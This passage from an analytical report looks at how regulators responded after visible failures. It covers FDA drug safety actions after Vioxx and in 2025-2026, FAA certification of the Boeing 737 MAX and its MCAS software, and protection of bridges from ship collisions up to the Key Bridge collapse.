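### The FDA after the withdrawal

The FDA's list of drugs submitted to it from 1993 to 2004 shows that the agency added three boxed warnings to these drugs from 2001 to 2004 and 17 from 2005 to 2007. One of the three came eight weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

These numbers are a tally of the FDA's list, not a controlled study, and they exaggerate the change because the agency often gives the same warning to a whole class of drugs. The 17 include four antipsychotics, three antidepressants, two diabetes drugs and two painkillers. Counting each class once leaves ten. The antidepressant warnings came out of a dispute about suicidal thoughts in young people that had begun before the withdrawal. Even so, ten in three years is a much faster rate than three in four years.

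Before Vioxx, seven other drugs on the list had left the market for safety reasons between 1998 and 2001, including the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. No similar wave of warnings followed those withdrawals. Vioxx had far more users than most of the others, and its withdrawal led to Senate hearings at which Graham criticised his own agency.

The FDA also approved fewer new drugs after 2004, with 36 that year, 20 in 2005, 22 in 2006 and 18 in 2007. This drop is weak evidence of a stricter standard, because the 2004 total was unusually high, up from 27 the year before, and companies may have submitted fewer or weaker drugs in the later years.

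Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of September 2007, which also included the five-yearly renewal of user fees. The law let the FDA require companies to study a drug after approval. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, it also set a timetable for negotiating new safety labels and let the agency impose a change if the company would not agree, which the agency could not do during the Vioxx negotiations. *Use of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2020) explains that the agency could also demand a plan for controlling a drug's risks, with measures such as training for prescribers or a register of patients.

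These powers took effect in March 2008, more than seven years after VIGOR. They addressed the failure more directly than the 1962 effectiveness rule had addressed thalidomide, because they would have let the FDA require Merck to run a placebo-controlled heart trial. But the law mostly tightened control of drugs already on sale and changed little about what a company had to prove before approval.

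### Whether the 2007 law sped up safety action

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2026) followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and measured how long the FDA took to first act on a safety problem, through a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. After accounting for differences between the drugs, the study found no statistically significant change since the law.

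This doesn't show that the law had no effect. The best estimate was that the first action came in 40% of the time it had taken before, but the confidence interval ran from 15% to 107%, so the data fit anything from a large speedup to a slight slowdown.

Among drugs that needed action within five years, the typical wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant difference. The share of drugs with such early action also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%, but that change could be due to chance. Newer drugs might have been safer, or the FDA might have missed more of their problems. The study was not designed to show what caused any of these changes.

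The first safety action came sooner for drugs whose makers had to run a safety study from the start. For orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, it took about eight times as long as for other drugs, probably because so few patients take them that harm is hard to detect.

### A heart-safety rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA approved the diabetes drug Avandia on 25 May 1999, five days after Vioxx. In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who had also warned about Vioxx, and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a combined analysis of 42 trials. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with Avandia as with other treatments or a placebo. The result barely reached statistical significance, and most of the trials had not been designed to study heart attacks. GlaxoSmithKline, the drug's maker, had given the FDA a similar analysis in 2006.

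In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance for all new drugs for type 2 diabetes. It asked companies to estimate how much a drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, and it set limits on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

- At 1.8 or more, the company needed a larger trial before approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run a large trial afterwards.
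- Below 1.3, the company generally did not need a further heart trial.

The stricter limit required far more data. For a drug that has no effect on the heart, a trial with two equal groups needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes or deaths to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out 1.3. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, reaching 611 events means following about 10,000 people for three years.

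The guidance came a little over two years after GlaxoSmithKline's analysis, a much shorter lag than for Vioxx. Analysis of a disputed signal triggered it, though the memory of Vioxx probably made the FDA act faster.

The FDA severely restricted Avandia in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The FDA had therefore based a costly requirement for a whole class of drugs partly on a danger it later judged much less likely.

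The required trials were still useful. The early ones generally found that the new drugs did not raise the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. But one found 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients taking saxagliptin, a problem that smaller trials could easily have missed. Others revealed benefits that nobody had been required to look for. In 2015 a trial found that empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38% in patients who already had heart disease. Doctors began choosing some diabetes drugs to protect the heart as well as lower blood sugar.

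In March 2020, after a decade of mostly reassuring results, the FDA proposed dropping the numerical limits. Its draft instead asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a drug before approval, including older patients and people with heart or kidney disease. That is less than a seventh of the roughly 30,000 in the calculation above. The FDA had tightened its standards on weak evidence, then proposed relaxing them once it had better evidence.

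### The Elevidys deaths

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that progressively weakens boys' muscles. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's centre for biological products, extended the therapy's approval to patients who could no longer walk. He overruled reviewers who thought the evidence of benefit was too weak.

In June 2025 the FDA announced it was investigating two deaths from liver failure among patients who could not walk. Sarepta, the manufacturer, stopped supplying the drug for them. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments, and the company at first refused but agreed within days. The FDA soon let treatment resume for patients who could walk. According to BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*, the agency also revoked a special status it had given Sarepta's gene-delivery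 technology weeks earlier, citing three deaths linked to the technology.

In November the FDA (2025) added a boxed warning and limited Elevidys to patients aged four or older who could still walk. It also required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year to study liver damage. The 2007 law had given the FDA these powers over labels and later studies.

The FDA acted after a visible failure, but it reached a new label about five months after announcing its investigation, compared with 17 months after VIGOR for Vioxx. Its new powers probably helped. The link to the drug was also much easier to see, because the patients were boys hospitalized with liver damage within two months of a single infusion. The reviewers' earlier objections had concerned the drug's benefit rather than liver failure, but even a rare fatal side effect can outweigh a doubtful benefit.

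### Faster approval in 2025 and 2026

While the FDA was restricting Elevidys, its leaders were speeding up approval of other drugs. In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary announced a voucher for faster review of drugs that served national priorities, including lower prices and domestic manufacturing. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months for these reviews, compared with at least six months under the agency's other priority programmes. The agency said the standard for approval was the same. By mid-July 2026 it had listed nine approvals under the programme.

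At a public hearing in June 2026, patient and industry groups asked the FDA to pause its voucher programme, citing secrecy and the risk of political interference, according to BioSpace's *Stakeholders want Makary’s voucher program paused, calls for FDA independence*. A letter submitted to the hearing's docket and published by the consumer group CSPI (2026) also argued that the short timeline endangered patients. In November the FDA quietly paused the programme, as Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. The pause appears to have followed criticism of the programme rather than harm from a drug approved through it.

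A more lasting change may be the number of trials that the FDA expects. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough. Vinay Prasad had succeeded Marks as head of the biologics centre. By Prasad and Makary's figures, a second trial cuts the chance that a useless drug passes from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Dropping it would let through about 40 times as many useless drugs if nothing else stopped them. It would also let through some effective drugs that would have failed one of two trials by chance.

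Prasad and Makary argue that the comparison is misleading because companies now understand how their drugs work and rarely test useless ones. Evidence from biology or related drugs can provide some of the assurance that a second trial used to give. They also note that two badly designed trials can be worse than one good trial, and say reviewers will examine a single trial more closely. They would still ask for two trials in some cases, such as when a drug's mechanism is unclear.

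Their point about quality is right, but a second trial also guards against chance results, which good design can't eliminate. They also expect a "surge in drug development", and the saving of $30 million to $150 million per trial could attract weak candidates as well as promising ones. Reviewers would then have to rely more on the supporting evidence to reject useless drugs.

The change may be smaller in practice than on paper. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 already had only one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA has had explicit legal authority since 1997 to accept one trial with supporting evidence.

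Makary resigned in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner in May. In July Diamantas backed away from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles and on podcasts, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026). But the one-trial policy no longer rested only on a journal article. In June the FDA had issued draft guidance that appeared to let a single trial suffice in more circumstances, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

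The FDA is also becoming more flexible about rare diseases. Under principles published in 2025, if other evidence supports the result, it can accept a trial in which every patient receives the drug. In October 2026 it announced a broader plan to "reimagine" how it regulates rare disease treatments, as Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. Small trials may be the only practical choice when few people have a disease. But Doernberg and colleagues' results suggest that the FDA will take longest to discover harm from orphan drugs.

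The FDA has not become more lenient in every decision. In November 2026 it rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy for the second time, citing "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

The agency is making these changes with fewer staff and without a permanent head. It had more than 1,000 vacancies in November after a mass departure in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). At the end of that month, the health secretary chose Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas as acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

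## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner crash is public within hours, whereas a dangerous drug can harm people for years before anyone notices, so aviation is a good test of whether one visible failure is enough to make a reviewer act. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft in March 2017, let airlines keep flying it after the first crash.

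### How an airliner gets its certificates

A new airliner needs three approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate lets the manufacturer build the aircraft. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

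A manufacturer that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate and avoid a complete new investigation of the design. Boeing did this for the MAX, the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. If a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it, but this depends heavily on someone telling the FAA that the feature is new.

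Under delegated certification, the FAA chooses which documents in a manufacturer's certification plans its own engineers will approve and leaves the rest to authorised representatives, who work for the manufacturer. The FAA argues that this frees its staff to concentrate on critical and novel features. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing, had about 40 employees in 2021.

The drawback of delegation is a conflict between safety and the pressure to get an aircraft to market, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* points out. Congress nevertheless favoured more delegation. In October 2018, the month of the first crash, it passed a law directing the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of its power to delegate.

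By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

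Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time. An earlier version on a military tanker used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

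Boeing's senior managers on the MAX programme approved the redesign of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

FAA pilots who flew the MAX in tests that summer knew about the wider range, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. But key certification engineers did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had sometimes called it new.

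Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorised representatives, who was supposed to be acting for the FAA, approved the plan.

The FAA had meanwhile kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it gave up that authority shortly before certification. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the first assessment. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate paper on it. Boeing and the FAA produced 88 such papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

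Boeing had warnings about MCAS as early as November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within about four seconds. In December 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. The committee found no evidence that Boeing ever gave the FAA the simulator result. Under delegated certification, a warning could therefore reach someone acting for the FAA without reaching the agency itself.

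The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Stricter enforcement of the existing standard might therefore not have caught the fault.

### After the first crash

On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft by switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser.

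The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It told pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves without being commanded, but it did not mention MCAS because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency later said the name might have confused pilots in an emergency because it was not in their manuals. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

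On 3 December, FAA staff estimated how dangerous the MAX would be if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated in error. Even with the emergency directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths. They presented the analysis to a review board in Seattle on 11 December.

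The danger looked much smaller over a few months. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they log 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 MAX aircraft by March 2019. A fleet of that size would log 258 aircraft-years in the eight months to July 2019, when the FAA expected the software fix. On these rough figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was a little under 3%.

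But the same figures also implied less than a 4% chance of any such crash by October 2018, when the first one happened. Airlines then had only about 240 MAX aircraft and had been flying them for 17 months, so they had logged at most 340 aircraft-years. The comparison is loose, because the estimate assumed that pilots had received the directive. Still, the crash was a good reason to doubt the estimate.

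The weakest assumption was that 99 pilots out of 100 would respond correctly. If a crash requires both a false activation and a crew that fails to control it, the predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to the crew failure rate. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes. Two crews had faced the fault by then, and one of them had lost the aircraft. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they gave little support to the assumed rate of 1%.

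### Why the FAA did not ground the aircraft

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that airliner designers treat pilots as part of the system and rely on them to do certain things. The FAA had already decided by early November that a design change was necessary, and it saw the directive as a temporary measure until Boeing changed the software.

Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator after the crashes, testified in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. But he later acknowledged in written answers that after the Lion Air crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The FAA could tell from this that MCAS was dangerous, without waiting another year for the official investigation to finish.

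It is also unclear who saw the estimate. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to tell the House committee which senior officials knew about it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues told two members of Congress that the crash was a "one-off" and focused on the Lion Air pilots' mistakes. That month an FAA office drafted a review of how MCAS had passed certification. The draft found room for improvement but no violation by Boeing.

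Between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft and continued to argue that pilots needed only written material about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate this proposal but warned Boeing that the training might be insufficient. It scheduled simulator tests for 13 March.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. China, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded the MAX by 12 March, but the FAA said that evening that its data did not justify doing so. The next day Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also showed him a part from the wreckage suggesting that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS activates only when they are. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

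Accounts differ on what happened inside the FAA during those three days. Some engineers noticed the similarities and urged an immediate grounding, but Flying reported that senior officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says the same inspector general's review found that officials were waiting for better data. According to CNN (2023), the review concluded that the decision was consistent with the FAA's usual processes but that those processes were outdated.

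The first crash led to a directive and a redesign, but it did not stop the flights. The FAA learned little new about the software from the second crash, but that crash made it much harder to blame one crew or one badly maintained aircraft.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The FAA had also settled for a partial remedy in 1972. On 12 June that year, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure below the cabin collapsed part of the floor and damaged the control cables running through it. The pilots landed in Detroit and everyone survived. The same type of door had blown out during a ground test in 1970.

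FAA staff prepared a directive that would have required changes to the door. Instead, the head of the agency informally agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would ask airlines to make the changes through service bulletins, which did not have the legal force of a directive.

On 3 March 1974 the same kind of door blew open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people on board died. Factory records wrongly listed a plate meant to prevent the failure as fitted to this aircraft. The FAA then made changes to the door compulsory.

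The Paris crash came almost 21 months after the near miss, while the second MAX crash came just over four months after the first. In both cases the FAA quickly identified the faulty part, then relied on people to make up for it until a permanent fix was in place. It relied on mechanics and ground staff for the DC-10 and on pilots for the MAX. The door may also have seemed less dangerous than it was because people survived the 1972 near miss, and near misses are commonly misread this way.

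### The 2020 certification law

The FAA kept the MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months, until it approved a new design and new pilot training in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares two sensors. While the aircraft was grounded, engineers found other faults, including a software problem unrelated to MCAS that could also have made the stabiliser move without a command.

The new review also had weaknesses. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA therefore risked again accepting an assumption about pilot reactions that had already proved wrong in service.

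The FAA published a plan for changes to certification in May 2020, in response to an official committee's review, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law made it illegal to interfere with employees doing delegated work and ordered extensive changes to how the FAA supervises them. It also required new attention to how pilots respond to alerts and automation, and repealed two parts of the 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to speed up certification.

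The 2020 law also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, reporting them and deciding what to do about them. The FAA had already started work on such a rule in 2014 to meet an international standard, but had not proposed one by September 2021. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to manufacturers in April 2024.

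A decade earlier, a disaster had also moved an existing reform forward for airlines. Congress required them to adopt formal safety management in 2010, after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed the same pattern.

### A rule that took at least 14 years

The FAA's rule on hidden failures came after a much longer delay. A hidden, or latent, failure is one that nobody detects when it happens. For example, a backup system can stop working without warning, and the crew finds out only when the main system fails too.

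In an invented example, a main system and its backup each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour of flight. If mechanics test the backup before every one-hour flight, the chance that the backup is already broken and the main system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 20 billion. If they test it only every 1,000 hours, the backup has flown an average of 500 hours since its last test. The chance is then a thousand times higher, about 1 in 20 million, although neither system has become less reliable.

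Under the earlier rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. It also makes the inspections needed to find such failures mandatory.

The dates give different lags depending on which recommendation counts as the first:

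| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | The FAA asks advisory groups to review safety assessments for several aircraft systems |
| October 2003 | Europe adopts one group's recommendations |
| March 2006 | The FAA asks a new group to reconcile the groups' conflicting criteria |
| May 2010 | The new group recommends consistent criteria |
| January 2020 | Europe adopts them |
| December 2022 | The FAA proposes its rule |
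| September 2024 | The rule takes effect |

The lag was 14 years and four months from the agreed criteria of May 2010, and nearly 21 years from the earlier recommendations that Europe had adopted by October 2003. Reconciling those recommendations explains some of the delay, but not the twelve and a half years between the final recommendation and the FAA's proposal. European regulators adopted the same criteria in less than ten years.

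The FAA cites both advances in flight-control technology and accidents, incidents and faults in service as reasons for the rule. The MAX crashes probably added pressure, since the 2020 law had a section on system safety assessments, but the FAA did not design the rule around MCAS. The Lion Air sensor failure was active rather than hidden, and a single sensor could set off MCAS.

The rule applies to manufacturers seeking new type certificates, so the thousands of airliners already in service do not have to meet it. S&P made a similar choice when it tightened its mortgage model only for new securities. The choice is easier to justify in aviation, because redesigning an aircraft costs far more than recalculating a rating, and the FAA can still order changes to existing aircraft to fix individual faults.

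### Directives issued before an accident

The FAA issues airworthiness directives, which require airlines to inspect, repair or replace a part. Airlines and repair stations must report serious defects, and the FAA looks for patterns in their reports. It also uses voluntary reports, its own inspections and accident investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of these sources can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, so the directives are the best evidence against the view that aviation safety depends on crashes.

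In June 2019, the FAA ordered inspections of 737s whose slat tracks, the rails that guide panels on the front edge of the wing, might be weak. A manufacturing fault prompted the order, not a crash. This is an imperfect example of acting before a failure, because the FAA was under intense scrutiny after grounding the MAX three months earlier.

Counting airworthiness directives by what prompted them would be the best test of how often the FAA acts early. The reporting system shows only that the agency can act early. Many directives follow cracks or malfunctions, so they were prompted by a near miss or a failed test rather than by analysis alone.

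The safety record suggests that the aviation industry learns from more than crashes. Worldwide, fatal accidents fell from about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 to less than 0.4 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. American airlines went more than nine years without a passenger death after the Buffalo crash of February 2009. With so few accidents to study, researchers turned to incidents and reports of unsafe practices. Better aircraft and training also contributed to the decline, so it can't be used to measure the effect of directives.

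Airworthiness directives work best on faults that show up as worn parts or repeated malfunctions. Airlines saw almost no such signs with MCAS, because false activations were rare and even the first could destroy the aircraft.

### Stricter supervision, then more delegation

The FAA responded faster to the MAX's next serious failure. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and later that month it stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production.

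The FAA thus grounded planes within a day of a near miss, though it had not done so in the four months after a crash that killed 189 people. The agency had probably become more cautious, but this decision was also easier. No one could blame the pilots for a missing panel. Mechanics could also inspect an aircraft in hours, so a grounding cost airlines much less than waiting for new software.

The FAA has since relaxed some of its stricter supervision. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. In October it raised the limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 42.

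## Bridges and ship collisions

After a ship brought down a Florida bridge in 1980, American highway officials wrote a standard for protecting bridges from ships, but the federal government made it compulsory only for new bridges. In 2024 a ship brought down an older bridge in Baltimore that the requirement didn't cover. The FAA's rule on hidden failures also applies only to new designs, but it will eventually cover every airliner because old aircraft retire. Bridges can stay in use for more than a century, so older ones can remain exempt for much longer.

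### The Sunshine Skyway and the 1991 guide

On 9 May 1980 severe weather overtook the bulk carrier *Summit Venture* as it approached the Sunshine Skyway Bridge near Tampa, and the ship hit one of the bridge's piers. About 1,300 feet of roadway fell into the bay, along with a bus, a pickup truck and six cars, and 35 people died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can only recommend changes. In 1981 it asked the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) to develop standards for protecting piers, since none existed. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes what followed. In 1988 the FHWA and 11 states sponsored research on a design code. In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents state highway departments, published a guide to calculating the risk that a ship will destroy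 a bridge. Since 1994 the FHWA has required new bridges on the main national network to meet a standard based on the guide.

The Skyway's collapse, a visible failure, prompted the change, which came 13 years after the NTSB's recommendation. The University of Maryland had already studied pier protection for the Coast Guard in 1979, before the collapse and about 15 years before the change.

Florida acted sooner on its own bridge. The new Skyway, built in 1986, has artificial islands around its main piers. Dolphins, freestanding structures up to 60 feet across that stop or deflect stray ships, protect the piers on either side.

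AASHTO also advised owners in 1991 to assess their existing bridges, and it repeated the advice in 2009. Neither AASHTO nor the FHWA could make owners do it.

### How engineers calculate the risk

The guide's main method estimates the annual frequency of collapse (AF), which is the chance that a ship will bring the bridge down in a given year:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

- N is the number of ships of a given type and size that pass each year.
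- PA is the chance that a ship goes astray.
- PG is the chance that a stray ship hits the pier.
- PC is the chance that the pier collapses when hit.
- PF is a protection factor, which is 1 if nothing shields the pier and falls towards 0 as protection improves.

Engineers calculate the expected number of collapses per year for every exposed pier and every class of ship, then add up the results. The limit is 0.0001 for a critical bridge, or one collapse in 10,000 years, and 0.001 for an ordinary one.

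In an invented example, 2,000 ships pass an unprotected pier each year. One in 10,000 goes astray, 5% of stray ships hit the pier, and 20% of hits destroy it. The expected frequency of collapse is 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002 per year, or one collapse in 500 years. If traffic doubles and the ships become heavy enough to destroy the pier in 40% of hits, the frequency rises to 0.008, although the bridge hasn't changed. Dolphins (protective structures built in the water near the pier) that block nine out of ten stray ships would reduce it to 0.0008.

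### Warnings in Baltimore

The Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in 1977. The design standard of the time didn't mention ships, but the engineers installed four dolphins, each 28 feet across, and put fenders of timber and crushable concrete around the two main piers. In 1980, the year the Skyway fell, a 390-foot container ship called the *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship, and the pier suffered only minor damage. Workers then rebuilt the fender to its original design.

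That near miss showed that the fender could stop a small ship, but later ships were much larger. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) cites the minutes of a harbour safety committee meeting in March 2006. A state transportation official told the committee that the 1991 guide did not apply to the area's bridges because they all predated it. A representative of the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, said that its designers had not built it to withstand a large ship. The committee discussed pier protection for years afterwards, without result.

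The authority never calculated the bridge's risk. Maryland officials almost certainly knew about the method, since the state's highway agency had a member on the committee that developed the 2009 edition of the guide. Inspectors examined the bridge in 2021 and 2023 and found it in satisfactory condition, with its pier protection "functioning properly". But they were checking for deterioration, so a fender in perfect condition could pass even if it was too weak.

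On 26 March 2024 a loose wire caused a blackout on the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship with about ten times the displacement of the *Blue Nagoya*. The *Dali* missed the dolphins and hit Pier 17 with more than four times the force the pier could withstand. The main spans collapsed, killing six road workers.

### Almost 30 times the limit

The NTSB then did the calculation itself, using recent shipping traffic. It calculated an annual collapse frequency of 0.002921, or about one collapse every 340 years. That frequency was almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge. Nearly all the risk came from the two main piers, which stood only 200 feet from the edge of the shipping channel.

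If the risk had been the same every year, the chance of at least one collapse in the bridge's 47 years would have been 1 − (1 − 0.002921)⁴⁷, or about 13%. A bridge exactly at the limit would have had a chance of about 0.5%.

The true chance of the Key Bridge collapsing between 1977 and 2024 was probably below 13%, because the annual risk grew over time. The largest container ships were about 700 feet long when the bridge opened, and some now exceed 1,300 feet. The enlarged Panama Canal opened to bigger ships in 2016, and the cargo passing through Baltimore's port rose by 72% between 2013 and 2023. If the annual risk had climbed in a straight line from zero in 1977 to 0.002921 in 2024, the chance of a collapse over those years would have been about 7%. The owner would therefore have needed to repeat any 1991 assessment as traffic changed.

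Maryland rejected the criticism. The construction magazine ENR reports in *NTSB Says Key Bridge Was Vulnerable to Collapse* (2025) that the authority called the disaster "the sole fault of the Dali" and its owners and operators. The authority also said that hundreds of thousands of vessels had passed safely under the bridge in 50 years.

That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ocean-going ships made 3,775 passages under the bridge in 2023, so the NTSB's estimate implies about one collapse per 1.3 million passages. At that rate, 300,000 ships would have a 79% chance of passing without bringing the bridge down. Blaming the ship doesn't settle whether the bridge needed better protection, because pier protection is meant to limit the damage when a ship fails. Preventing blackouts would not have been enough either. Of the 328 bridge strikes by large ocean-going vessels that the NTSB identified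 from 2002 to 2023, investigators cited a loss of power or propulsion in only 15.

### The exemption for existing bridges

The FHWA's legal authority to demand assessments of existing bridges covers only how much traffic they can carry. Another reason for leaving old bridges out of the 1994 requirement was that strengthening them is expensive. Sameh Badie, an engineering professor at George Washington University, told Politico (*These bridges are at risk of disaster*, 2026) that a state might find its bridge above the limit and have no money to fix it.

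Whether protection is worth the expense depends on the risk of collapse, as a rough calculation shows. The Delaware River Port Authority expects to pay $100 million to $150 million to protect each of two bridges near Philadelphia. Maryland may have to spend $5.2 billion to replace the Key Bridge. At the Key Bridge's level of risk, the expected cost of a collapse was about $15 million a year, so protection at the Philadelphia price would have paid for itself in seven to ten years if it worked perfectly. This estimate overstates the case for protection because the replacement will be a better bridge, but it also leaves out the deaths and the closure of the port. For a bridge exactly at the limit, the expected cost would be only about $0.5 million a year, and the same protection would be hard to justify.

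Owners could not know which kind of bridge they had without doing the calculation, which costs far less than new dolphins. The exemption meant they had to do neither the calculation nor the construction, much as rating agencies had not applied their new models to old mortgage securities.

Highway officials did assess existing bridges for another danger, scour, which occurs when flowing water washes away the ground around a bridge's foundations. According to a 2008 FHWA memo, owners had rated 18,233 bridges as critically vulnerable based on assessments or calculations, compared with 2,671 based on scour already observed. Getting owners to act was harder. The FHWA had asked its field offices in 2006 to report on the owners' plans but had received only a few responses.

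### The 68 unassessed bridges

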